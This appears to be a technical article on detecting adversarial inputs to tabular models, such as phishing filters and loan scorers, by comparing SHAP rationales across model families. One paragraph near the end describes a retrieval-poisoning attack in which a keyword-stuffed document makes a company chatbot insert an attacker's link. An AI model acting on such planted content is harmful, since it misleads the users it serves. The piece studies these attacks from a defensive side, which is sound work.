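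The background, the set of rows that supplies values for absent features, can by itself make rationales disagree, like the baseline row in the gender example. Consider a linear model with weights 1, 1 and 2. If all three features average zero in the background, the row (1, 1, 0.5) has the attributions (1, 1, 1). If the third feature averages 1, perhaps because the background contains only phishing addresses, its attribution becomes −1. The two lists of attributions have a cosine similarity of 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement.

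A defender using the SHAP library can easily compare two different quantities by mistake, by supplying a background dataset for the neural network but not for the trees. The library's tree explainer works without a background, but it then uses the number of training rows that followed each branch. Supplying the same large background to every model may not be enough either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) had to override a setting to stop the library from silently drawing a random 100 rows from a larger background.

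Such random draws can change which feature ranks as most important. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, each time with a different random background of 100 rows. For a transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A defender can avoid most of this noise by using the same background rows for every model and query. Some noise may remain with Kernel SHAP, a method that works with any model, because it also randomly samples which groups of features to test when there are too many to test them all.

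Categorical features can make the two models' lists of attributions differ in length, because a neural network usually receives a feature such as housing status as several columns, one per category, while some tree ensembles accept it directly. A common shortcut is to add up the columns' attributions, an option described in the documentation of Seldon's explanation software. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that this sum is generally wrong.

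Two models that make identical decisions can have different attributions if they encode a feature differently. Suppose a tree approves a loan only if income is high, the "owns home" column is 1 and the "rents" column is 0. The applicant is a homeowner with a high income, and the background is one tenant with a low income. The tree approves only when all three values come from the applicant, so each column receives a third of the credit, and housing receives two thirds in total. If a second model made the same decisions from a single housing feature, housing and income would each receive half. In a simulation by Amoukou and colleagues, the choice of encoding even changed the signs of some attributions.

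The remedy is to treat all the columns that encode a categorical feature as one player in the Shapley game, so that they are always present or absent together. *groupShapley* (2021) proposes this approach. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' attributions "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players organised in groups. TreeSHAP, the usual fast algorithm for trees, cannot compute such group attributions in its standard form, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows how to adapt it.

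The last adjustment removes differences in overall size. If one linear model's weights are twice another's and both have a mean score of zero, the models always give the same verdict, but the first model's attributions are twice as large. The Euclidean distance between their lists can then be huge. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length makes them identical. However, this also gives a list of very small attributions as much weight as a list of large ones. When a row is close to average in every feature, all its attributions are near zero, and their direction may be mostly noise. The defender can skip the comparison for such rows, but will then miss any manipulation that only this comparison would reveal.

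### Four measures of agreement

Three of the four measures below come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which compares different explanation methods applied to the same model. The defence instead applies one method to different models. The measures are based on interviews with 25 data scientists, 24 of whom considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable. Most looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

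Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the attributions of feature $i$ in the two models, and $d$ for the number of features. Cosine similarity, the measure that uses the actual sizes, is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Its formula divides by both lengths, so the lists need no separate normalisation. Its weakness is that large attributions outweigh small ones. The lists (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.96, although the models disagree about the sign of two of the three attributions.

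Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the positions of feature $i$ in the two rankings, and there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d\,(d^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, which is a serious drawback for a table with many unimportant features. The phishing dataset has 63 features in total. If one model's most important feature drops to tenth place in the other and the next nine each move up one, $\rho$ is still 0.998. If the top 13 features stay in place and the other 50 are in random order, $\rho$ falls to about 0.5 on average. Rank correlation would therefore barely fall when the main reason for a verdict changes, but would fall a lot because of noise among features that hardly matter.

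*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses rank correlation to compare explanations from different types of model, because the people who read explanations work with rankings. A detector has no such readers, so it can also use the sizes of the attributions.

Top-k overlap looks only at the most important features. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs, the overlap is

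$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}.$$

The overlap between two top-$k$ feature sets ignores the order of the features and the sign and size of their importance values, and its meaning depends on $k$. Krishna and colleagues used the top five features for a dataset with only seven, so any two lists shared at least three features, an overlap of 0.6. With 63 features, two random lists would share only 8% of their top five on average. The overlap can also change when two features of almost equal importance swap places at the cut-off. When Hwang and colleagues reran their explanations, the change in the top three features exceeded a randomised reference in up to 49% of comparisons, while the change measured by Euclidean distance did so in 0% after rounding.

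Sign agreement is stricter than top-k overlap, since it counts only the shared features that also have the same sign:

$$\frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : \operatorname{sign}(a_i) = \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\}|}{k}.$$

The comparison detects when a feature counts towards phishing in one model and against it in the other. But if $k$ covers all the features, a feature's importance can go from trivial to decisive without affecting the result, as long as its sign stays the same.

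### A worked example

Suppose a phishing filter uses the length of the address, the number of dots and the number of digits, each rescaled to have a mean of zero. Model 1 has the weights (1, 1, 2) and model 2 has (1.5, 1.5, 0.2), so digits matter a lot to the first and very little to the second. Each attribution is weight times value, and a positive sum means phishing. A cosine below 0.7 raises an alarm. (A real defence would use different model families, but with two linear models anyone can check the numbers by hand.)

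| Row (length, dots, digits) | Model 1: attributions, sum | Model 2: attributions, sum | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phishing address, unaltered (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1), 3: phishing | (1.5, 1.5, 0.1), 3.1: phishing | 0.84 | No alarm |
| Same, digits moved to −1.25 | (1, 1, −2.5), −0.5: harmless | (1.5, 1.5, −0.25), 2.75: phishing | 0.59 | Caught |
| Same, dots moved to −1.2 and digits to 0 | (1, −1.2, 0), −0.2: harmless | (1.5, −1.8, 0), −0.3: harmless | 1.00 | Missed |
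| Honest address (−1, −1, 1.5) | (−1, −1, 3), 1: phishing | (−1.5, −1.5, 0.3), −2.7: harmless | 0.55 | False alarm |
| Second phishing address, unaltered (−0.5, 0.45, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.45, 0.2), 0.15: phishing | (−0.75, 0.675, 0.02), −0.055: harmless | 0.96 | No alarm |
| Same, digits moved to −1 | (−0.5, 0.45, −2), −2.05: harmless | (−0.75, 0.675, −0.2), −0.275: harmless | 0.50 | Caught |
| Same, digits moved to 0 | (−0.5, 0.45, 0), −0.05: harmless | (−0.75, 0.675, 0), −0.075: harmless | 1.00 | Missed |

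The best case for comparing rationales is the second phishing address with its digits moved to −1. Both models classify it as harmless, so a vote would miss it. But model 1 relies almost entirely on the digits and model 2 mainly on the length, and the cosine drops to 0.50.

Moving the digits only as far as 0 also fools model 1 but does not trigger the alarm. The digits then contribute nothing to either model, and length and dots have the same relative weight in both, so the two lists are exactly proportional. The same thing happens when the attacker changes the dots of the first address. Comparing rationales can reveal an attack that a vote misses, but only when the altered feature contributes differently to the models.

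In this example the cosine depends on a single quantity, the size of the digits value relative to the other two. If the three values are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$,

$$\cos = \frac{1.5 + 0.4\,t}{\sqrt{(1+4t)(2.25+0.04t)}}, \qquad t = \frac{x_3^2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

The alarm goes off when $|x_3|$ exceeds about 0.6 times $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, and stops again above about 6.3 times, when digits dominate both lists. For the first phishing address, the limit is 0.85. An attacker who changes only the digits has to push $x_3$ below −1 to fool model 1, which sets off the alarm. For the second address, the limit is 0.40, but any value below 0.025 fools model 1, so the attacker can use values between −0.40 and 0.025 without setting off the alarm. The comparison therefore protects the clear-cut phishing address much better than the borderline one.

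The formula also shows that the alarm responds to unusual digits whether or not an attacker caused them. If the first address had a digits value of 1 instead of 0.5, both models would correctly classify it as phishing, but the cosine would still be only 0.65. The honest address raises a false alarm for the same reason.

Other measures give different results for the same attacks. When the digits of the second address move to −1, the rank correlation by size falls from 1 to −0.5 and the overlap of the top two features falls from 1 to 0.5. Sign agreement over all three features stays at 1, so it does not detect the attack. For the first address with its digits at −1.25, the rank correlation depends on how the attributions are ranked. It is −1 when they are ranked by size, because digits come first in one model and last in the other, but +1 when they are ranked as signed numbers, because digits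 are the most negative in both.

### Setting the threshold

The 0.7 in the example is arbitrary. In practice the defender would take honest rows that the models did not see in training, compute the similarity for each, and sort the results. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes where 1% of the honest rows fall below it:

$$\tau = \text{the } \alpha\text{-quantile of } s(x) \text{ over honest rows } x, \qquad \alpha = 0.01,$$

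where $s(x)$ is the similarity of the two rationales for row $x$. The defender needs no examples of attacks to do this, which is convenient, since future attacks may not resemble past ones. Attacks are necessary only to estimate the detection rate.

The number of honest rows matters when the target false-alarm rate is low. With 1,000 rows, the threshold for a 1% target depends on the ten lowest similarities, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 rows, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. These figures assume that future honest rows resemble the validation rows. If applicants' circumstances or the style of web addresses change, the defender has to set the threshold again. Undetected attacks among the supposedly honest rows also pull the threshold down, because their similarities are low, and a lower threshold misses more attacks.

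Research on explanations sets thresholds in other ways, which don't suit a detector. Thackshanaramana counts a rank correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, whatever the dataset. Hwang and colleagues compare disagreement with what randomly generated attributions and rankings would produce. That shows whether two explanations differ as much as they would by chance, but a defender needs to know whether they differ more than usual for unmanipulated rows. Models of different families can disagree considerably about unmanipulated rows, so the right threshold may be well above or below 0.5.

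A well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a measure that ranks the rows badly. In the worked example, the honest address has a cosine of 0.55 and the first caught attack has 0.59, so any threshold that catches that attack also flags the honest address. Lowering the threshold to 0.52 removes the false alarm but catches only the attack at 0.50.

The defender can avoid some false alarms by checking only rows that the main model accepts. Phishers want the verdict "harmless" and loan applicants want approval, so an attacker gains nothing from a row that the main model still rejects. If model 1 is the main model in the example, it has already blocked the honest address, so a false alarm about it does no further harm. The threshold should then come from honest rows that the main model accepted, since their similarities may be distributed differently from those of other honest rows.

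### Adding the verdicts

Comparing rationales does not rule out comparing verdicts as well. Kapri, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *Using image conversion techniques to detect adversarial examples in machine learning models*, look for discrepancies in both the attributions and the predictions. The simplest way to combine them is to raise an alarm if the verdicts differ or the similarity is too low:

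$$\text{alarm if } y_A \neq y_B \ \text{ or } \ s(x) < \tau,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two models' verdicts.

In the worked example, this rule flags one more row, the unaltered second phishing address, which model 1 recognises and model 2 misses. This is strictly a false alarm, because nobody altered the row to fool a model, though the flag would still be useful to a bank. Requiring both signs of trouble would be worse, because it would miss the attack on which the models agree, the only case where the rationales reveal an attack that a vote would miss.

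The combined rule's false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the rates for comparing verdicts and comparing rationales. With a badly matched pair, such as the linear model and the transformer on the electricity data, differing verdicts alone would reach or exceed any reasonable limit on false alarms. With a better-matched pair that disagrees on, say, 0.4% of honest rows, a defender aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate can allow the rationale comparison a rate of up to 0.6%. The defender can also reduce false alarms by counting the verdicts as different only when the models' probabilities are far apart.

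### The cost of more models

With $m$ models, the defender computes $m$ lists of attributions and can compare $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or three pairs for three models and ten for five. Almost all the computation goes into the attributions rather than the comparisons, and the amount depends heavily on the type of model.

Explaining a linear model's prediction takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. For trees, TreeSHAP is fast and exact. When it uses a background dataset, its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000. Neural networks take the longest to explain if the defender uses Kernel SHAP. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 rows of a credit dataset with only ten features, or nearly ten seconds per row. With 1,024 groups of features and 100 background rows,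 a single explanation can take over 100,000 model evaluations.

A ten-second wait is acceptable for a loan application but far too long for a filter that checks links while a chatbot is answering. The SHAP library includes a dedicated algorithm for neural networks, DeepExplainer, although Lin and Fukuyama write that there is none. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses DeepExplainer for its network. It is much faster than Kernel SHAP, but its results are approximate.

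Grouping encoded columns also reduces the number of feature subsets to evaluate. The 50 category columns of the COMPAS data have about a million billion possible subsets, while the eight original features have 256. In simulations with categorical features, *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) found that methods requiring separate columns needed too much computation to run with more than four features.

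More models also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each pair has a false-alarm rate of 1% and any pair can trigger the alarm, the overall rate can reach 3% with three models, which form three pairs, and 10% with five models, which form ten. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the defender has to find the lowest similarity among all the pairs for each honest row and use those values to set the threshold. With five models, comparing only the main model with each of the others reduces the ten pairs to four, and loses little if the main model alone decides which rows to accept.

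## The published table-to-image detector and its results

Kapri and colleagues turn the row into an image, pass it to a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network designed for pictures, and compare this network's behaviour with that of the original tabular model. Their paper, published in *Applied Soft Computing* in September 2025, also presents a second detector that works on the images alone, without comparing rationales. The details of both detectors here come from the paper's abstract, which contains no formulas or table of results.

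### Turning a row into an image

A CNN slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across an image, and each filter responds to a pattern among neighbouring pixels. This works for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Table columns have no natural neighbours, so whoever converts the table into an image must choose which features to put side by side.

Kapri and colleagues do not name their conversion method in the abstract. *Table2Image* (2024), which proposes another method, mentions two earlier ones that illustrate the main options, DeepInsight and IGTD. DeepInsight treats each feature as a point, described by its values in all the training rows, and projects the points onto a plane so that similar features land close together. It then divides the plane into pixels. When several features land on the same pixel, the pixel shows their average.

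IGTD gives every feature its own pixel. It ranks all pairs of features from most to least similar, ranks all pairs of pixels from nearest to farthest, and looks for the arrangement in which the two rankings match best. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of features $i$ and $j$ as a pair, and $q_{ij}$ is the rank of the two pixels they occupy, it reduces

$$\sum_{i<j} |r_{ij} - q_{ij}|$$

by swapping features and keeping the swaps that help.

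For example, a phishing filter might have four features to arrange in an image of two pixels by two. The feature pairs, ranked from most to least similar, might be length and digits, length and dots, digits and dots, dots and port, digits and port, and length and port. The four adjacent pairs of pixels tie for nearest, so each gets the average rank of 2.5, and the two diagonal pairs each get 5.5. There are only three possible arrangements, ignoring rotations and reflections. The absolute differences between the feature ranks and pixel ranks add up to 9 when length is diagonally opposite port, and to 11 and 13 in the other two arrangements, so IGTD would choose the first.

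The defender works out the pixel arrangement once, from the training data, so only the brightness of the pixels changes from row to row. A common choice is to rescale each feature so that its lowest training value is black and its highest is white.

The 63 features of the phishing dataset fit into an eight-by-eight image with one blank pixel. A loan table with ten features needs only a four-by-three image. A single three-by-three filter covers most of that image, so a CNN has little to exploit. Table-to-image conversion has mostly worked well on tables with many features. Missing values are also a problem because the network can easily confuse an empty pixel with a low value.

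Rounding can help the defender. If incomes run from zero to $500,000 and the image has the usual 256 levels of grey, one level covers about $1,960. The shortest step across the linear lender's boundary included a false income increase of $850, which would more often than not leave the income pixel unchanged. The false increase would then be missing from the CNN's input, making a difference between the two models more likely. But the same rounding also hides real differences between honest applicants, and it barely affects larger lies, since an extra $10,000 shifts the pixel by about five levels. Storing the pixels as unrounded decimals removes both the benefit and the loss of detail.

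### From pixels back to features

The tabular model's rationale has one number per feature, while a CNN's rationale normally has one per pixel. Kapri and colleagues compare feature attributions, so they must relate the two somehow, but the abstract does not describe how.

With an arrangement like IGTD's, the defender can look up each feature's pixel and read its attribution. If the method is SHAP, blank pixels have zero attribution because they are the same in every image, so adding one to a group of pixels never changes the score.

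Attributions are harder to interpret when features share a pixel. If digits and dots share a pixel with an attribution of +0.4, each feature might have contributed +0.2, or one might have contributed +0.9 and the other −0.5. Splitting the attribution equally could hide the kind of disagreement that the detector is designed to find. An attacker could also raise one feature and lower the other so that their average stays the same. This might help the defence, since the CNN's prediction for the row would not change but the tabular model's would.

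Grad-CAM, a popular way of explaining CNNs, would be a poor choice here. It produces a coarse heat map of the regions that supported a verdict, so the heat can spread to nearby pixels. This does little harm in a photograph, but in a converted table those pixels represent other features. The standard version also discards negative contributions, so the defender could not check whether the two models agree on the sign of each feature's contribution.

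The defender can avoid the mapping problem altogether by treating the conversion as part of the model. If $T$ converts a row into an image and $g$ is the CNN's score for that image, then

$$h(x) = g(T(x))$$

takes an ordinary row and returns a score. Kernel SHAP can explain $h$ directly. It fills in the absent features in the row first and draws the image afterwards, which yields one attribution per feature even where several share a pixel. This makes a slow method slower still, because every evaluation needs a new image.

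The abstract also leaves unclear how the detector reaches its decision. It gives no similarity measure, threshold or rule for combining the attributions with the predictions. Any of the similarity measures that Krishna and colleagues describe could fit.

### The detector that compares nothing

The second detector uses transfer learning, which means reusing a network already trained for another purpose. Kapri and colleagues start with a large image classifier and use it to find signs of manipulation in the converted rows. In transfer learning, the defender usually keeps most of the network's weights, since its early layers already respond to edges and textures, and trains only the last part on the new task. This saves a lot of training, and Kapri and colleagues report "minimal training overhead".

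This detector does not use a second model or compare rationales, so its success would not be evidence for Fujitsu's idea. It is supervised, which means it learns from rows labelled as honest or manipulated and depends on the attacks in its training data. Kapri and colleagues call only the comparison method "model- and attack-agnostic", meaning it is not tied to one type of model or attack.

If careless attacks leave impossible values in the manipulated rows used for training, a supervised detector can also score very well just by recognising those values, as a range check would. The abstract does not mention whether the attacks had to produce valid rows. A later article in the same journal, *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses* by Itzhakev and colleagues, measured the quality of manipulated rows for attacks on four target models. It found important differences between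 attack strategies, so the choice of attacks could greatly affect a detector's score.

### What "near-perfect" leaves open

Kapri and colleagues tested both detectors on seven tabular datasets with several types of attack. They report that both outperformed five existing detectors, "achieving near-perfect detection rates in most cases". The abstract does not identify the datasets, the attacked models, the attacks or the five existing detectors, and it gives no numerical detection or false-alarm rates.

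"Most cases" is vague. Two detectors, seven datasets and at least two attacks make at least 28 combinations. If there were exactly 28, fifteen near-perfect results would be enough for "most", and the other thirteen could be weaker. Fourteen of the fifteen could even come from the supervised detector, and only one from the comparison of rationales. That extreme reading is probably wrong, since Kapri and colleagues praise both detectors. But anyone who wants to rely on the comparison method needs to see its results separately and know which cases went badly. Small tables and attacks on features that both models rightly use would be natural places to look.

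The missing false-alarm rate matters just as much, because when attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly every attack.

It is also hard to tell what produces the good results. The image contains only information that was already in the row, because the conversion just rearranges and rescales the row's values. Any advantage must come from the CNN learning a different decision boundary, or different reasons, than the tabular model. An ordinary neural network given the unconverted row might do this equally well and would be simpler to run and explain.

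The abstract also does not mention a test of the detector without its attributions. Such a test would show how much the attributions add, which matters because comparing the models' verdicts may already catch many attacks. Most of the credit rows that Mathov and colleagues built to fool a neural network failed to fool tree-based models. If rows built against trees failed on a CNN about as often, comparing verdicts would catch most of them, and the attributions would be needed only for the rest. The reported results therefore support the detector as a whole, but they do not yet show that comparing rationales is what makes it effective.

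The abstract also does not mention an adaptive attacker who knows about the CNN and tries to fool both models at once. An attack-agnostic detector, which works without knowing which attack produced a row, can still fail against someone who designed the row to evade it.

### The link to Fujitsu and use in practice

The paper probably grew out of the research that Fujitsu announced in 2023, but this is an inference. Elovici co-wrote the paper and, in Fujitsu's announcement, described a "breakthrough" on tabular data by researchers from the company and Ben-Gurion University. Both the paper and the announcement describe comparing the rationales of different models. However, the announcement does not mention images, and it refers to "various different AI models", whereas the paper compares two representations of the data. The university's entry for the paper lists the six authors without their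 employers and does not mention Fujitsu's product.

The wider partnership makes the link plausible but does not confirm it. Ben-Gurion University describes a three-year contract with Fujitsu to develop security technology for AI systems. One of the initial projects aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as new kinds of fraud in network communications. That problem is related, but a detector for it would not have to compare models.

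Fujitsu put phishing detection into an application that people could try. Fujitsu's *User Manual for Conversational Generative AI Application* (2023) describes the application as designed for experimenting with chatbots on business data, so its release does not show that a company relied on the filter in its daily work. Fujitsu's *Conversational Generative AI* page still includes the feature. The page is undated but lists GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It explains what users see when the filter finds a suspicious address, but not how the filter finds it.

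By July 2025 Fujitsu was presenting the filter alongside a somewhat different threat. The slides of Kojima's presentation (Fujitsu, 2025) show an attacker getting a harmless-looking document into the collection that a company's chatbot searches for answers. The document is stuffed with keywords such as "travel expenses", so the chatbot retrieves it when an employee asks how to claim expenses, and the answer then contains the attacker's link. Checking links in the answer makes sense against this attack, whether or not the filter compares rationales.

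Other Fujitsu documents suggest a shift towards protecting language models. The answer on testing in Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two tools developed with Ben-Gurion University. One scans language models for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, and the other blocks harmful prompts and answers. An undated list of research technologies Fujitsu offers for trial includes the scanner and several tools for securing document search, but neither phishing detection nor a detector for tabular data. Fujitsu may not have dropped them, because it lists its commercial products elsewhere and a broader tool may include the phishing filter. None of these documents describes a lender or a payment company using the technique, or shows that the phishing filter converts addresses into images.

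## How much rationales differ without an attack

Comparing rationales can reveal an attack only if the attack makes them differ more than they normally do. Models from different families normally give very different rationales, even when they are all fairly accurate and reach the same verdict.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Thackshanaramana measured this by training four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets. To separate the models' reasons from their predictions, Thackshanaramana used only test rows for which all five models predicted the same class, computed each model's SHAP attributions, and compared every pair of models by rank correlation, making 93,510 comparisons.

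On average, all five models gave the same verdict on only 68.3% of the unmanipulated test rows. A defence that raised an alarm at any difference would therefore have wrongly flagged nearly a third of them. The models used default settings, and a carefully matched pair would agree more often.

The models often had different reasons for the verdicts they shared. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. Two tree ensembles had an average correlation of 0.676, while a tree ensemble and the logistic regression averaged 0.415. A separate experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

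| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and neural network | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The two models' three most important features differed in 76.8% of the comparisons, and in 8.0% they had none in common. In the Adult census data, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top three features for 199 of 200 people. XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on education, sex and age.

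Models can agree more when one feature dominates. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. All three relied most on the same dementia score, but their next most important features differed. This study is weaker evidence because it compares averages over many patients and the neural network was trained only on patients with complete records.

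Thackshanaramana found a correlation of 1.000 between XGBoost models trained on the same rows with different random seeds, and an average of 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. The 0.676 for different tree ensembles is a better guide to agreement within a family.

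These figures may also overstate the gap between families, because Thackshanaramana explained the trees with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression with Kernel SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that disagreement between methods is informative only if they treat absent features in the same way. Random noise in Kernel SHAP was small, but repeating the calculation would not reveal a systematic difference between the two algorithms.

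Thackshanaramana also tried LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to altered copies of the row. Across five datasets, pairs of tree models averaged 0.658, and pairs of a tree model and a linear model averaged 0.580. This gap of 0.078 is much smaller than the 0.261 gap with SHAP, but LIME's linear fits probably make the models look more alike than they are.

### Why model families disagree

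Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose that two independent features average zero, and that a tree ensemble has learned the score

$$f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \alpha x_1 x_2.$$

The Shapley formula splits the interaction equally between the two features, so the first receives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha x_1 x_2,$$

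and the second receives $\beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha x_1 x_2$. The linear model that best fits this score has the same $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ but no interaction, so its attributions are just $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$.

If all three coefficients are 1, a row with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$ has the attributions (1, −2) in the tree ensemble and (2, −1) in the linear model. The feature that matters more is therefore $x_2$ in the tree ensemble but $x_1$ in the linear model. Both models will still classify the row as phishing if its other features are suspicious enough.

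According to the paper's main theorem, collecting more data does not close this gap, and more interactions widen it. The results are consistent with this, since the models agreed less on tables with more features, which offer more possible interactions. The average correlation between tree ensembles and logistic regression was only 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features, so they may also disagree substantially on the 63-feature phishing data, even without an attack.

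A single curved effect is enough to make trees and linear models give different attributions, so interactions can't be the whole explanation. The theorem, however, implies that the gap disappears when there are no interactions. If very short and very long addresses are both suspicious, a tree ensemble can learn this and a linear model cannot, so they will give length different attributions even if it interacts with no other feature.

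The theorem also makes an exception for families that can represent the same functions. Large tree ensembles and neural networks can both approximate almost any function, so with enough data their rationales should converge. But in the experiment, their rationales agreed no better than those of linear models and neural networks. Thackshanaramana suspects this is partly due to the randomness of neural network training, which would also explain why the rationales of two neural networks agree so poorly.

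### The cost of choosing different models

This is a difficulty for the defence because the differences between models that stop a manipulated row from transferring also make their rationales differ on unmanipulated rows. Pairs of tree models and neural networks have the largest share of correlations below 0.5. These pairs had seemed the most reasonable choice because attacks on a tree ensemble transfer less well to a conventional neural network than to another tree ensemble. Two boosted ensembles have higher average correlations, 0.71 to 0.73, but would probably make the same mistake on a manipulated row.

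The defender can limit false alarms from disagreement on honest rows by lowering the threshold, but will then miss more attacks. Thackshanaramana's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.21 for the correlations within a dataset. If the correlations follow a bell curve, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 0.18 for two tree ensembles and −0.08 for a tree ensemble and a linear model. The second pair would raise an alarm only when the two models ranked the features in almost unrelated or opposite orders. Real correlations won't follow a bell curve exactly, so these thresholds are rough.

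Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score for rationales. For $k$ models that give a row the same verdict, it is the average rank correlation over all pairs:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x), \phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr),$$

where $\phi_{M_i}(x)$ is the list of attributions from model $M_i$. A score above 0.7 means that the rationale is probably stable, and one below 0.5 means that nobody should present any single model's rationale as the reason for the decision. To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

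A detector could use this same score and treat a low value as a sign of manipulation. But low values were common in Thackshanaramana's data, even though nobody had attacked the rows. The paper also suggests that disagreement is concentrated near the decision boundary, but reports no measurements of this. Many attacks stop just after crossing the boundary, so honest borderline applicants might be the ones the detector most often mistakes for attackers.

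### Random variation from explaining and retraining

A model's rationale for a row can also change when the defender retrains the model or reruns the explanation. To separate these effects, Hwang and colleagues explained the same trained model repeatedly, and also trained the model five times with the explanation settings fixed.

On the two small datasets (392 patients and 988 loan applicants), retraining the model generally changed the rationales more than explaining the same model again. On the two large datasets (about 45,000 rows each), the reverse was generally true. This fits the idea that a model trained on few rows depends more on chance. But a large dataset does not guarantee stable explanations. The transformer's most important feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons on the large credit dataset, compared with 4.4% on the small credit dataset and 5.9% on the patient data.

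A model's rationale can be unstable even when its prediction is confident. The transformer gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five explanations had the same top three features. The feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. On the large credit dataset, several types of model had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

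Some of this noise remains even when the background rows are always the same. Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training rows of the small credit dataset as the background, and the neural networks' top three features still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 subsets, and Kernel SHAP tested at most 1,024 of them. The patient data has only eight features, so Kernel SHAP could test all 256 subsets, and the changes almost disappeared. A phishing filter with 63 features is much closer to the credit dataset.

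TreeSHAP does not sample subsets at random, so this noise mainly affects the neural network in a mixed pair. Retraining can affect both models, and the defender has to set the threshold again each time.

### How far attacks move a rationale

To be detected this way, an attack also has to change the rationales by more than they ordinarily vary. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how far SHAP attributions move under attack on one dataset of phishing pages, with 48 features, and three of network traffic, with 10, 43 and 83 features.

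They attacked neural networks with two gradient-based methods, PGD and its single-step predecessor FGSM. Against random forests and XGBoost they used HopSkipJump, ZOO and Square Attack, which need only the model's answers. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. No attack could move a feature by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

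Rajhans and Khawarey call the movement of a model's attributions drift. If $\bar D(\epsilon)$ is the average absolute change per feature when the attack has size $\epsilon$, their Explainability Stability Index is

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\epsilon)}{\bar D(\epsilon_{\max})}\, d\epsilon.$$

The index is 0.5 if drift grows linearly with the size of the attack, and close to 0 if even the smallest attack causes the full drift. It depends only on the shape of the drift curve, so doubling every change in attribution would not affect it. Rajhans and Khawarey therefore advise against using it to compare the amount of drift in different models.

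| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

All the values are low, so most of the drift happened at small attack sizes. XGBoost's value of 0.056 is the lowest possible with the study's ten evenly spaced attack sizes, if drift never shrinks as the attack grows. XGBoost's attributions must therefore have moved about as far at an attack size of 0.033 standard deviations as at 0.3.

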